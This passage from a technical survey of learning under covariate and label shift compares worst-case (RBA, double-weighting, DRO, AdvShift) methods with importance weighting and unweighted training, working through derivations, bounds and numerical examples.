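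The proof has a gap because Steinwart assumes that the training examples come from the same distribution on which the loss counts, which is not true under covariate shift. Liu and colleagues connect the two distributions by noting that source data can represent the minimiser of the expected target loss, but this doesn't establish that a classifier fitted to a finite source sample approaches that minimiser. The gap can probably be closed, because the weighted loss has a bounded slope whatever the weights are, and such proofs mainly rely on bounded slopes. Steinwart also assumes a compact set of inputs. If both densities are continuous and positive on such a set, r(x) stays between two positive bounds, and multiplying by it does not prevent the scores from approximating any continuous function. This argument doesn't cover the normal distributions above, because their inputs range over the whole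 real line.

In a small demonstration, Liu and colleagues drew source and target data from closely overlapping distributions with 20% noise. With a Gaussian kernel, target accuracy was 0.774 with 200 examples, 0.789 with 300 and 0.815 with 400. If the noise consisted of flipped labels, the best achievable accuracy was about 0.80, so the last figure is probably partly due to chance. In a similar problem with 10% noise, they compared kernel RBA with importance-weighted kernel logistic regression over 20 repetitions, with 100 to 300 examples. The weighted method varied more, which they attribute to a few noisy points with large weights that shifted the decision boundary. Both demonstrations used source and target distributions that were close together, where convergence should be easiest to see.

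### From log loss to classification errors

A corollary extends the result to 0-1 loss, the share of inputs a classifier mislabels. The corollary requires p(x) > 0 and q(x) > 0 at every input. Where the source has no data, the prediction stays uniform regardless of sample size.

Take two classes. Let η(x) be the true probability of a positive label and η̂(x) the fitted one. The fitted classifier does worse than the best one only where η̂ and η lie on opposite sides of one half. Its extra error rate at such an input is |2η − 1|, which is at most 2|η̂ − η|. Averaging over the target and applying Jensen's inequality gives

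extra 0-1 loss ≤ 2√(E_q[(η̂(x) − η(x))²]).

Log loss penalises wrong probabilities at least quadratically: the extra log loss at an input is at least (C/2)(η̂ − η)² for some constant C > 0. Substituting this gives

**extra 0-1 loss ≤ 2√((2/C) · E_q[extra log loss])**.

The square root covers the whole expression, including the extra log loss. If the extra log loss tends to zero, the extra classification error does too.

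With natural logarithms, C can be 4, so the bound is the square root of twice the extra log loss. If the extra log loss is 0.005 nats (0.007 bits), the extra error is at most 10 percentage points. To guarantee at most one percentage point, the extra log loss must be no more than 0.00005 nats. The actual increase in errors is often much smaller. In group B, predicting 65% instead of 89.8% adds 0.16 nats of log loss but no errors, because both predictions favor the same label.

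### No rate, and no guarantee for an estimated ratio

An analyst can't use the consistency results to determine how many examples are enough. Other learning methods share this limitation. Steinwart and Scovel (2004), in *When do Support Vector Machines learn fast?*, cite a theorem of Devroye that no learning algorithm can approach the lowest possible error at a uniform rate for all distributions. Proving a rate therefore requires further assumptions, as in the analysis of kernel ridge regression under covariate shift. For kernel RBA, the rate would probably depend on how well functions in the kernel's space can approximate w(x) times the log odds, and it could be slow under a large shift.

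When the source covers the target and the kernel is universal, unweighted kernel logistic regression, like kernel RBA, can learn p(y|x) throughout the target distribution. Consistency is therefore no reason to prefer kernel RBA to simpler methods, and any advantage must come from how it behaves with limited data.

The theorem also assumes an accurate ratio, and Liu and colleagues leave the analysis of an estimated one to future work. The ratio's accuracy may matter less in the limit. With a universal kernel and a vanishing penalty, replacing r(x) with any continuous, positive function should give the same p(y|x), because the scores adjust to cancel the change. With a finite sample, the penalty prevents full cancellation, so an error in the ratio changes how confident the predictions are, and the theorem does not bound the resulting loss.

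## Other worst-case methods and what their adversaries control

In the RBA game, the adversary chooses label probabilities, the target inputs stay fixed, and the score is log loss. Other worst-case methods change one or more of these. The basic guarantee has the same form in most of them. If the averages and the solution are exact and the real target is among the adversary's options, the expected target loss is no higher than the value of the game.

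| Method | What the adversary chooses | What the analyst needs besides labelled source data |
|---|---|---|
| RBA for classification errors, or with feature views | Label probabilities | Target inputs and the ratio r(x), or ratios for parts of the input |
| Robust regression | Distribution of the outcome at each input | The ratio r(x) |
| Double weighting | Label probabilities | Target inputs and a cap on the source weights |
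| Fair RBA | Label probabilities | The ratio r(x) and everyone's group membership |
| DRO over inputs | Distribution of inputs | A set of allowed input distributions |
| DRO over examples | Joint distribution of inputs and labels | A limit on the size of the shift |
| DRO over groups or classes | Group or class proportions | The groups and a limit on the size of the shift |

### Classification errors instead of log loss

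An analyst who only needs a label for each input may care about 0-1 loss rather than log loss. Liu and Ziebart's 2017 paper extends the game to any loss given by a table with one entry for each pair of predicted and actual labels. The adversary must still match the source averages of the features.

Write s_y = r(x) θ·f(x, y) for the score of label y. For a fixed θ, the game splits into a separate zero-sum game at each input. If the analyst gives label y probability P̂(y), the adversary's payoff from choosing y is 1 − P̂(y) + s_y. The analyst wants to make the largest of these payoffs, V, as small as possible. This is a linear program: minimise V subject to V ≥ 1 − P̂(y) + s_y for every label, with probabilities that add up to one. It also has an explicit solution, which Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, write as

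V = 1 + max over non-empty sets S of labels of (Σ_{y∈S} s_y − 1)/|S|,

**P̂(y) = max(0, 1 + s_y − V)**.

Suppose three labels have scores of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.6. The maximum comes from the set containing the first two labels, so V = 0.85 and the probabilities are 0.65, 0.35 and 0. If r(x) were a quarter as large, the probabilities would be 0.45, 0.375 and 0.175. A small ratio again moves the prediction towards uniform, but here a label can get a probability of exactly zero, which never happens with log loss.

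For two classes, the probability of a positive label is ½ + ½ r(x)d, cut off at 0 and 1, where d is the difference between the two values of θ·f(x, y). The prediction becomes certain when r(x)d reaches 1. This fits Liu and Ziebart's two-dimensional examples, where the 0-1 classifier was more certain than the log-loss classifier in the region where source and target overlapped.

The adversary's label probabilities now differ from the analyst's. With two classes, the adversary makes both labels equally likely wherever the analyst's prediction is strictly between 0 and 1. To find θ, the analyst uses only source examples, comparing their average features under the adversary's labels with the averages under the observed labels.

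In the two-group example with 89.8% positives in the source, the solution is θ = 0.25. The analyst labels everyone in group A positive and each member of group B positive with probability 0.53. The expected target error is 40%, both when each group has 89.8% positives and when group A has 100% and group B has 49%. Labelling everyone positive would give errors of 10.2% and 40.8% in these two cases. Randomising lowers the worst-case error by less than one percentage point, but raises the error by about 30 points if the groups are alike.

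An analyst can avoid this by always choosing the most probable label. With two classes, doing so at most doubles the randomised rule's expected error, and here it raises the worst case only to 40.8%. Segovia-Martín and colleagues note that the most probable label depends only on θ·f(x, y), so the analyst needs the ratio for training but not for labelling new inputs.

If the true label probabilities match the source averages, the randomised classifier's expected target error is at most the value of the game. That value never exceeds 1 − 1/k, the error rate of guessing uniformly among k classes. Liu and Ziebart's finite-sample bound on the worst-case loss also covers 0-1 loss, but it assumes accurate densities and an exact solution of the game at each input.

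### Separate ratios for separate features

Liu and Ziebart's generalisation distribution g(x), which lies between source and target, can differ between groups of features. They call each group a view. One of their examples uses documents in two languages, where one language is the same in the source and the target and the other changes. For a view that uses only the inputs x_v, they take the distribution of x_v from the source and that of the remaining inputs from the target:

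g(x) = p(x_v) q(x_rest|x_v).

The predictor then multiplies this view's score by p(x_v)/q(x_v) instead of the full r(x). To compute the view's source average, the analyst weights each example by q(x_rest|x_v)/p(x_rest|x_v). The analyst can estimate both ratios with two classifiers that separate source from target, one using all the inputs and one using only x_v. In their benchmark experiments, Liu and Ziebart treated a single input as a view of this kind if its shift, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions, was below 0.1, and otherwise used the full ratio.

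Suppose one input shifts from N(0, 1) to N(2, 1), and a second, independent input does not shift. With views, the ratio for the second input is 1, so its score keeps its full strength even where the first input is rare in the source. But the analyst must compute its source average with the full importance weights, which again reduce the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 18.

Under covariate shift, the true label probabilities satisfy the reweighted constraints in expectation for any g that the source covers. A poor choice of g therefore makes the averages noisy or the predictions too cautious, but it rules out the true probabilities only if the ratios or the averages are inaccurate. Liu and Ziebart instead describe the choice of g as an assumption about which features generalise.

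### Regression

In *Robust Covariate Shift Regression*, Chen, Monfort and colleagues (2016) apply the worst-case approach to numerical outcomes. They object that reweighting extrapolates heavily and can make large errors. Liu and Ziebart group this regression method with the RBA classifier.

The derivation for classes carries over, with one complication. A numerical outcome has no uniform distribution to fall back on, so where r(x) = 0 the adversary could spread the outcome without limit. One solution is to choose a base prediction, such as N(μ₀, σ₀²), and measure log loss relative to it. If the features are y, y² and xy, and the base is wide enough, the worst-case prediction is the base density multiplied by exp(−½ a r(x)(y − m(x))²) and rescaled. Here a is a positive constant and m(x) a straight line, both fitted through the multipliers. This is a normal distribution with

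1/variance = 1/σ₀² + a r(x),  mean = variance × [μ₀/σ₀² + a r(x) m(x)].

With a base of N(0, 4), a = 1 and m(x) = 3, the predicted mean is 2.8 at r = 4, 2.4 at r = 1, 1.5 at r = 0.25 and 0 at r = 0. The corresponding variances are 0.24, 0.8, 2 and 4.

The analyst can always predict the base itself, so the value of this game is at most zero. Therefore, if the true outcome distribution matches the source averages, the prediction's expected target log loss is no worse than the base's. The base plays the role of uniform guessing in classification, but the analyst has to choose it, and far from the source data the predicted mean is only as good as μ₀.

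### Weighting both the source and the target

Importance weighting has trouble where w(x) is large, and RBA can have trouble where r(x) is large. Segovia-Martín and colleagues point out that an RBA classifier may then make confident predictions at only a few target inputs. Their method belongs to a family called minimax risk classifiers, and it limits both ratios by using a weight β(x) for source examples and a weight α(x) for target inputs, with

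α(x) q(x) = β(x) p(x).

For any function h, the target average of α(x)h(x, y) then equals the source average of β(x)h(x, y). Importance weighting is the case α = 1 and β = w, and RBA is the case α = r and β = 1. A choice between them is

**β(x) = min(w(x), C),  α(x) = min(C r(x), 1)**.

No source weight exceeds C and no target weight exceeds 1. An input with w = 100 and a cap of C = 10 gets β = 10 and α = 0.1. Ordinary clipping would also use a source weight of 10 but would leave the target average unweighted, which causes bias. Here the weighted source and target averages still agree exactly. The method requires neither support condition, because α is zero where the source has no data and β is zero where the target has none.

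The adversary again chooses label probabilities at the target inputs. For each feature f_j, it must keep the target average of α(x)f_j(x, y) within λ_j of the estimate

τ_j = (1/n) Σᵢ β(xᵢ) f_j(xᵢ, yᵢ).

With log loss, the solution is P(y|x) ∝ exp(α(x) θ·f(x, y)).

In the two-group example with C = 2 and no slack, β is 0.25 for group A and 2 for group B, while α is 1 for A and 0.5 for B. With unlimited data, the target log loss is 0.50 bits if both groups have 89.8% positives and 0.93 bits if A has 100% and B has 49%. In the same two cases, weighted training gives 0.48 and 0.98 bits, and RBA gives 0.82 in both. Raising C to 4 turns the method into weighted training. Lowering C to 0.25, the smallest importance weight, makes it equivalent to RBA, because all source weights are then equal and θ absorbs the constant.

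**When the computed risk is an upper bound.** Let V be the worst-case loss that the analyst computes during training, and let e_j be the actual error of τ_j, meaning its distance from the true target average of α(x)f_j(x, y). Segovia-Martín and colleagues prove that

target loss ≤ V + Σⱼ (e_j − λ_j)|θ_j|.

If the slack λ_j is at least e_j for every feature, the sum is zero or negative and V is a true upper bound. If there is only one feature, with an error of 0.05, a slack of 0.03 and θ = 2, the loss could exceed V by up to 0.04.

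The practical algorithm chooses the smallest total slack for which at least one set of label probabilities satisfies the constraints, whether or not that slack covers e_j, which the analyst can't observe. The total can be zero even though the averages always contain some sampling error, so in practice V is only an approximate bound. The algorithm also tries several caps and keeps the one with the lowest V, which could favour caps for which V is too low. Segovia-Martín and colleagues report that the selected cap performed nearly as well as the best one they found by grid search.

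**The gain in effective sample size.** Let B be the largest importance weight. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of a weighted average to a multiple of the largest source weight divided by √n. With full importance weights this is B/√n. With a cap of C = B/√D, it is B/√(Dn), which full weighting would need D times as many examples to achieve. For zero slack, they state that with probability at least 1 − δ,

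target loss ≤ R∞ + M‖θ∞ − θ‖ √(2B² log(2/δ)/(Dn)).

R∞ is the minimax loss the analyst would get with exact averages, θ∞ is the corresponding parameter vector, and M is a limit on the size of the features.

The factor D applies to this bound, and the actual variance may fall by much less. In the two-group example, a cap of 2 gives D = 4, and the mean squared source weight falls by nearly a factor of 4, from 3.25 to 0.85. But if a group makes up 0.01% of the source and 1% of the target, its weight is 100. A cap of 10 then gives D = 100, yet the mean squared weight only halves, from 1.98 to 0.99. R∞ also changes with the cap and can rise or fall, as the losses in the two-group example show. For normal distributions with shifted means, B is infinite and the bound is uninformative, though an analyst can still choose a finite C and get an error of order C/√n.

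A lower cap makes predictions less confident, because α(x) is small wherever w(x) is much larger than C. This loss of confidence may be acceptable when there are few source examples.

If the densities are unknown, the analyst can estimate both sets of weights with a version of kernel mean matching. The method sets source weights between 0 and B/√D and target weights between 0 and 1 to bring the two weighted averages of the kernel's features as close together as possible. A constraint keeps the target weights from falling too far below 1. Without it, setting every weight to zero would match the averages perfectly. At D = 1 all target weights equal 1, and the method reduces to ordinary kernel mean matching.

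### Fairness on a target without labels

*Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* (Rezaei, Liu and colleagues, 2020) adds a fairness requirement to the RBA game. It focuses on equalised opportunity, which requires people with a positive true label to have the same chance of a positive prediction in each of two groups. For example, women and men who would repay a loan should be equally likely to be approved.

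Checking this on the target would require the true labels. Rezaei and colleagues use the adversary's labels instead, and add a penalty to the log loss for the difference in true positive rates between groups that these labels imply. The adversary must match the source averages and an estimate of how many people in the target belong to each group and have a positive label. This estimate comes from an ordinary RBA classifier. The analyst's and the adversary's probabilities now differ and have no closed form, so the algorithm finds the prediction for each person by binary search. A second binary search sets the penalty's weight so that the expected difference between groups is zero.

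This makes the classifier fair with respect to the adversary's labels, which may differ from the real ones. If a group is rare in the source, the RBA classifier's predictions for it may be close to 50%, and the estimated number of positives in that group could be far off. The method also needs group membership for every source and target example. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions regardless of the true labels, so the analyst can check it directly on the target.

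Rezaei and colleagues motivate the method partly by claiming that the finite-variance condition for importance weighting fails for two normal distributions with equal variances and slightly different means. This is incorrect, because if the means differ by μ standard deviations, the mean squared weight is exp(μ²), which is finite.

### Adversaries that choose the inputs

Distributionally robust optimisation lets the adversary choose the distribution of the data. The analyst doesn't need any target data, but has to specify a set of distributions that includes the target. Under covariate shift, the adversary picks a weight function w(x) from an allowed set, and the analyst solves

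min over f, max over w, of E_p[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y)].

Suppose a model must predict the same constant for everyone in the two groups, whose mean outcomes are 0 and 1. If the adversary can set group B's share of the target anywhere between 20% and 80%, predicting 0.5 minimizes the worst-case squared error, which is 0.25 whatever share the adversary chooses. An analyst who knew the share was 80% could reduce the error to 0.16.

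Under log loss or squared error, the true relation between input and label has the lowest expected loss at every input. If the model class contains it, no reweighting of the inputs can make another predictor better. So with unlimited data, an adversary that controls only the inputs matters only if the model is misspecified.

### When the worst case leads back to the ordinary classifier

A common version of DRO gives the adversary more power by letting it assign a weight u(x, y) to every input-label pair, as long as the weights average 1 and the resulting distribution stays within a distance ρ of the source. The distance is an f-divergence, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The adversary doesn't have to satisfy the covariate shift or label shift assumption, so it can also change p(y|x).

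Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that for 0-1 loss this game ranks classifiers in the same order as their source error, unless the worst-case error reaches 100%. Every example has a loss of either 0 or 1, so the adversary does best by giving all misclassified examples one large weight and all correctly classified ones a smaller weight. The worst-case error therefore depends only on the source error and rises with it, up to a maximum of 100%, so the classifier with the lowest source error always has the lowest worst-case error too. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence and ρ = 0.5, a source error of 10% gives a worst-case error of about 49%, and a source error of 20% gives about 66%.

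The result is weaker for the smooth losses that analysts use in practice. Hu and colleagues show that with unlimited data, a model class containing every function, and a standard loss such as logistic loss, the minimax classifier predicts the same labels as the best classifier for the source, at least on inputs that the worst-case distribution includes. For finite data and a model that outputs a single number, they show that any stationary point of the worst-case problem is also a stationary point of unweighted training with a steeper loss.

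The loss is steeper because the adversary gives more weight to examples with higher loss. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the weight is proportional to exp(ℓ/γ), where γ depends on ρ and on the losses. The logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the margin, which is positive for a correct prediction and negative for an error. If γ = 1, the weight is proportional to 1 + exp(−m), and multiplying the gradient of the logistic loss by 1 + exp(−m) gives the gradient of the exponential loss, exp(−m). An example with a margin of −5 has a logistic loss of about 5 but an exponential loss of about 148. If that example is mislabeled, robust training puts much more weight on fitting the wrong label.

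DRO doesn't always return the same classifier as ordinary training, because its steeper loss can produce a different one when the model is too simple. But Hu and colleagues argue that training with this loss still aims for the fewest errors on the source. In regression, by contrast, analysts usually evaluate with the same loss they train on, so a steeper loss may give real robustness, though with the same sensitivity to outliers.

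The proofs depend on the adversary being able to weight every pair separately, so they do not apply to RBA, where the target inputs are fixed and the labels must match source statistics. The result can still hold when the adversary can weight only inputs. If each input determines its label, u(x, y) is just a function of x, and the ranking by source error applies again.

### Adversaries that choose group or class proportions

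Hu and colleagues' remedy is to restrict the adversary to shifts that the analyst considers plausible. The analyst divides the source examples into groups z, for example by place or time of collection, and assumes that only the group proportions change, so that q(x, y|z) = p(x, y|z). All examples in a group then share one weight, and the adversary can't single out misclassified examples. For one choice of f-divergence (the Pearson divergence) and a small enough ρ, the worst-case risk is

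**R + √ρ · √(Σ_z p(z)(R_z − R)²)**,

where R is the ordinary source risk and R_z is the risk in group z. The second term is √ρ times the standard deviation of the risk across groups.

Suppose groups A and B make up 80% and 20% of the source. One classifier has an error of 5% in group A and 30% in group B, or 10% overall. Another has an error of 12% in both groups. With ρ = 0.25, the adversary can double group B's share to 40%, which raises the first classifier's error to 15% and leaves the second's at 12%. The second classifier therefore has the lower worst-case error despite its higher source error, which could not happen when the adversary weighted each example separately.

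Hu and colleagues prove that, for linear models with a suitable penalty, the fitted parameters approach the minimax solution at a rate of n^(−1/4) or better. The bound on the target loss depends on the grouping, because the real target may lie outside the adversary's set if the mix of examples changes within a group. The analyst also has to choose ρ. Hu and colleagues suggest estimating both terms of the formula by cross-validation and deciding how much of an increase in ordinary risk to accept for less variation between groups.

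When the groups are the classes, the assumption is label shift. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, study this case for large neural networks. They note that a standard network with an average error of about 24% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, had errors as high as about 80% in some classes. A target with many examples of those classes would be much harder. The adversary chooses class proportions π, and the analyst solves

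min over f, max over π, of Σ_y π(y) · (average loss in class y), subject to Σ_y π(y) log[π(y)/p(y)] ≤ ρ.

If all classes are equally common in the source and ρ = 0.1, the adversary could make half of them about 44% more common and the other half 44% less common. Without a limit on ρ, it would put all the weight on the class with the highest loss.

The unlimited version can be very pessimistic. In the pneumonia example, where half of the sick and 5% of the healthy have the symptom, the rule with the lowest worst-case error over all prevalences labels everyone with the symptom sick, along with a random 31% of those without it. Its error is 34% at every prevalence. At a prevalence of 5%, labeling everyone healthy would have an error of only 5%. Unlike a shift in inputs, a shift in class proportions changes p(y|x), so even an analyst with a perfect model of the source has to compromise between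 targets.

The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, AdvShift, alternates between the two players. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a small batch of source examples, multiply each loss by π(y)/p(y), and update the network as usual.
2. Multiply each π(y) by the exponential of a step size times the average loss in that class, so that harder classes gain weight.
3. If the previous proportions were further than ρ from the source, pull π back by averaging its logarithm with that of p. Then rescale π to add up to one.

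With two equally weighted classes, losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and a step size of 0.5, one update inside the limit changes π from 50% each to 38% and 62%. The update exponentiates the losses, so noise in a small batch can change the proportions a lot. Zhang and colleagues therefore cap the class losses at 2 for this step and add a small constant that keeps every proportion above zero.

They prove that, for bounded losses and under some smoothness conditions, the method gets within ε of a stationary point in O(ε^(−8)) iterations. This optimisation guarantee does not establish that the network has found the best minimax solution, or that its loss on new data from the worst allowed target will be low. They also acknowledge that the gap between training and validation performance grew as the shift became larger, and that the ρ used in training did not correspond to the size of shift the network could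 withstand.

AdvShift needs no target data, so it is useful when one model has to work in many places, such as a vehicle detector that a car uses across a city. If the analyst has unlabelled inputs from a single target, guarding against every nearby set of class proportions ignores the information in those inputs about the target's actual proportions.

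## The case for leaving the training data unweighted

An analyst can also train on the unweighted source data, because when the model class contains the true relation between input and label, the same model is best for both source and target.

The true relation has the lowest expected log loss or squared error at every input. An importance weight only multiplies the loss at each input by a constant, so the true relation remains the best fit under any positive weights, as in the example with a separate mean for each of groups A and B. Weighting therefore removes no bias but still adds variance.

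A small regression problem shows how much variance. Let y = βx plus noise of variance 1, with source inputs from N(0, 1) and target inputs from N(2, 1), and fit the slope β by least squares. The error of the unweighted slope has variance 1/n, and multiplying by E_q[x²] = 5 gives an expected squared error on the target of 5/n, excluding noise. For the weighted fit, the large-sample formula is

E_p[w²x²] / (n E_q[x²]) = 17 exp(4) / (5n) ≈ 186/n,

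because w(x)²p(x) is exp(4) times the density of N(4, 1), which has a mean square of 17. Weighting a thousand examples thus gives about the same accuracy as leaving 27 unweighted.

The comparison changes if the true relation is slightly curved. Suppose the curve makes the best unweighted line's squared error on the target 0.01 higher than that of the best line for the target. If the variances stay about the same, weighting gives the lower error only when 186/n is less than 0.01 + 5/n, which requires more than about 18,000 examples.

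The arguments above concern covariate shift. Under label shift, an analyst who trains without weights still has to correct the predicted probabilities with Bayes' rule, and this correction works only if those probabilities are accurate.

### Maximum likelihood in a well-specified model

Shimodaira showed that uniform weights are asymptotically best among weighted fits when the model is well specified. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) extended this result to finite samples and to comparisons with every other method. Maximum likelihood here means minimising the unweighted log loss on the source data.

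Their bound uses the Fisher information, the expected matrix of second derivatives of the log loss at the true parameters. Write I_S for this matrix under the source and I_T for the same matrix under the target. With d parameters and enough examples, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

excess target loss ≤ c · Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) · log(d/δ)/n,

where c is a constant and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. I_S⁻¹ describes how imprecisely the source data determine each parameter, and I_T describes how much an error in each parameter costs on the target. In the regression problem above, the trace is 5/1 = 5.

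They also prove that, for large enough n, no method can keep its expected excess loss below Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(50n) for all true parameters in a given neighbourhood. This matches the upper bound up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, so knowing the importance weights could not help much. Including the weights never makes the trace smaller, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

The result holds even when the weights are unbounded or don't exist. In one logistic regression example, the source inputs are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius √d, and the target inputs lie on the same sphere shifted by a distance r. The two surfaces meet only in a set of probability zero, so the support condition fails and weighted training is impossible. If the shift is perpendicular to the true parameter vector, the unweighted fit still has an excess loss of order (d + r²)/n, ignoring logarithmic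 factors. This is possible because the logistic formula determines p(y|x) even where the source has no data, but the source data can't be used to check whether the formula is correct there.

The guarantee holds only above a certain sample size. For this logistic regression, that threshold grows like d⁴(1 + r⁶), so with d = 10 inputs and r = 3 it is about 7 million times a constant and a logarithmic factor. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold may be much larger than necessary.

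They also argue that modern models have so many parameters that they are approximately well specified. That may be true, but the theorem requires more examples than parameters, an invertible Fisher information matrix, and (in its basic form) a training loss with a single minimum. A network with more parameters than training examples meets none of these conditions.

When the model is misspecified, the unweighted fit can converge to the wrong parameters. For this case, Ge and colleagues prove a bound for the weighted fit that also shrinks like 1/n but requires an upper limit on the weights. They prove that no method can do much better in one carefully constructed example, a much weaker optimality result than the one for well-specified models.

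### Kernel ridge regression when the weights have an upper limit

The argument for leaving out the weights has to change for kernel ridge regression, which minimises the average squared error plus a penalty λ‖f‖² over functions f in a kernel's space. The penalty biases the fit even when that space contains the true function f*, and the weights affect how large the bias is at different inputs.

Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, assume that f* is in the space and that no importance weight exceeds B. An unweighted fit that is close to f* on the source can't then be very far from it on the target. If h is the difference between the two functions,

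E_q[h²] = E_p[w h²] ≤ B · E_p[h²].

This alone shows that a shift multiplies the error by at most B. Their theorem is sharper. With noise of variance σ² and a large enough λ, the target error is, with high probability, at most

4λB‖f*‖² + 80σ²B (log n / n) Σⱼ μⱼ/(μⱼ + λB).

The first term comes from the penalty's bias and the second from noise. The μⱼ are the kernel's eigenvalues under the target distribution, and the sum roughly counts those larger than λB. This count is the number of independent components the fit has to estimate.

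The best λ shrinks as B grows. If the eigenvalues fall like 1/j², as is typical of functions with limited smoothness, the best λ is proportional to B^(−1/3) and the error to (B log n / n)^(2/3). When the largest weight is 8, the best penalty is half the one that would suit data without shift, and the error is about four times as large instead of eight. Ordinary cross-validation would tend to choose too strong a penalty because it estimates the source loss.

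Ma and colleagues also prove that for every B there are source and target distributions for which no method, with or without weights, can beat this rate by more than a logarithmic factor. In those cases n source examples are about as useful as n/B target examples. The analyst needs to know only B and doesn't have to know the weight of each example.

Without shift, minimising the squared error over all functions with a norm of at most ‖f*‖ would achieve the same rate as using a penalty. Under covariate shift, this constrained fit can fail. Ma and colleagues construct cases in which its error is at least a constant times B³/n². If B grows like n^(2/3), this error does not fall to zero, whereas the error of the penalised fit falls like n^(−2/9). The penalised fit succeeds because it has a much larger norm than f*. In simulations with 8,000 to 128,000 examples, its squared norm grew steadily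 with B.

These shifts are extreme, however. Ignoring constants and logarithms, B³/n² exceeds the penalised fit's error only when B is above n^(4/7), which for 8,000 examples means weights of about 170 or more.

*Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2023) extends this kind of analysis to other losses, including classification losses, and obtains rates that agree with those for squared error.

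### Kernel ridge regression when they do not

If the weights have no upper limit, the inequality linking the two errors no longer applies. For this case, Ma and colleagues assume only that the mean squared weight, E_p[w²], is at most V², and they return to weighted training, with weights capped at √(nV²). For a source of N(0, 1), a target of N(2, 1) and n = 1,000 examples, the cap is about 234. About 4% of the target distribution has weights above this cap, compared with 44% for the cap of 10 used earlier.

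The resulting error has the same form as before, with V² replacing B and log³ n replacing log n. The proof requires the kernel's eigenfunctions to be uniformly bounded. Ma and colleagues prove only that their argument for unweighted training no longer works here, not that unweighted training fails.

V² is never larger than the smallest valid B, and it can be far smaller. In the earlier example of a rare group with a weight of 100, V² is about 2. Apart from an additional log² n, the capped weighted fit then has a much better guarantee, even though the model is well specified. With 10,000 examples, log² n is about 85, so the advantage appears only in larger samples.

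### When the kernel's space does not contain the true function

Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, study kernel ridge regression without assuming that the kernel's function space contains the true function. They show that the fit converges to the function in that space closest to the true one in mean squared distance, and that the weights determine the distribution over which this distance is averaged. Unweighted training therefore converges to the best approximation under the source distribution, and importance-weighted training to the best one under the target. If the space contains the true function, both converge to it, so the weights make no difference in the limit.

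This extends Shimodaira's result from parametric models to kernels and, for some kernels, to approximations of neural networks. It also suggests why very flexible models often predict well under covariate shift. The closer a model class comes to containing the true relationship, the less its best approximations under the training and test distributions can differ.

The result requires the space to contain a best approximation, which it does not always do. A Gaussian kernel's space contains no step function, but it contains functions arbitrarily close to one, so none is the closest. If no weight exceeds B, an unweighted fit that converges to the step on the source also converges to it on the target. Weights can then affect how fast the error falls but not its limit. With a richer kernel, more data can therefore often overcome misspecification.

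Limited data can still make a large difference. Della Vecchia, De Vito and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression*, compared weighted and unweighted fits on four datasets of human activity recorded by sensors. They created a shift by training on one person's data and testing on another's, and estimated the weights by fitting a relative density ratio.

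They also reduce the time needed to compute the fit, which grows like n³. The Nyström method expresses the function using m randomly chosen training inputs instead of all n, which reduces the time to about m³ + m²n. They prove that a suitable m, much smaller than n, gives the same convergence rate as the full weighted fit.

| Dataset | Training examples | Unweighted error | Weighted error | Weighted error, Nyström | Training time, full and Nyström (seconds) |
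|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR70+ | 20,000 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 1,785 and 89 |
| HARChildren | 15,000 | 26.6 | 13.5 | 13.2 | 809 and 8.0 |
| HHAR | 15,500 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1,034 and 6.5 |
| WISDM | 25,000 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 3,364 and 9.9 |

Weighting reduced the mean squared error by 38% to 51%, even with a flexible Gaussian kernel and at least 15,000 examples. These are large gains for a correction that, in theory, well-specified models do not need. The experiment does not show why weighting helped. The kernel's function space may have matched the true function poorly, or cross-validation may have chosen a penalty that was too strong for the target. People probably also move differently during the same activity, which would violate the covariate shift assumption.

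For the well-specified case, Della Vecchia and colleagues prove error bounds that have the same rate in n with or without weights, but the unweighted bound grows faster with the largest weight. If that weight is 8 and the error falls like n^(−2/3), the bound grows by a factor of 8 without weights and 4 with them. Ma and colleagues obtain the factor of 4 without weights by using a smaller penalty λ. The difference therefore seems to come from the choice of λ and the proof, not from a real disadvantage of unweighted training.

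### Weights as separate penalties

The solution of weighted kernel ridge regression shows what the weights do in a flexible model. For source inputs x₁, …, xₙ with labels y, the prediction at x is

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λn W⁻¹)⁻¹ y,

where k(x) contains the similarities between x and the source inputs, K the similarities among those inputs, and W the weights on its diagonal. The weights appear only together with λ. Each example in effect has its own penalty, λn/w(xᵢ), so the fit follows heavily weighted labels more closely.

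If a training example has K(xᵢ, xᵢ) = 1 and is unlike all the others, its fitted value is yᵢ/(1 + λn/w(xᵢ)). When λn = 1, the fit reproduces 80% of the label at a weight of 4 and 20% at a weight of 0.25. When λn = 0.01, it reproduces 99.8% and 96% at those weights. As λ approaches zero, the function passes through every training label and the weights stop affecting it.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *High-Dimensional Kernel Methods under Covariate Shift*, analyse this formula when the number of inputs per example grows in proportion to the number of examples, and bound the variance and bias of the fit separately. When λ is close to zero, their bound on the bias has one part that depends on the weights and shrinks to zero as λ does, and another that depends only on the shift, so no weighting can reduce it. With a larger, well-chosen λ, the bias can tend to zero.

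They also conclude that reweighting can reduce variance. This doesn't conflict with the discussion of importance weights above, because their result allows arbitrary weights. Their example makes all the weights small, which is the same as using a larger λ. The result does not show that true importance weights reduce variance, and since the analysis provides only upper bounds, it can't establish how weighted and unweighted fits compare.

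### Class weights in deep networks

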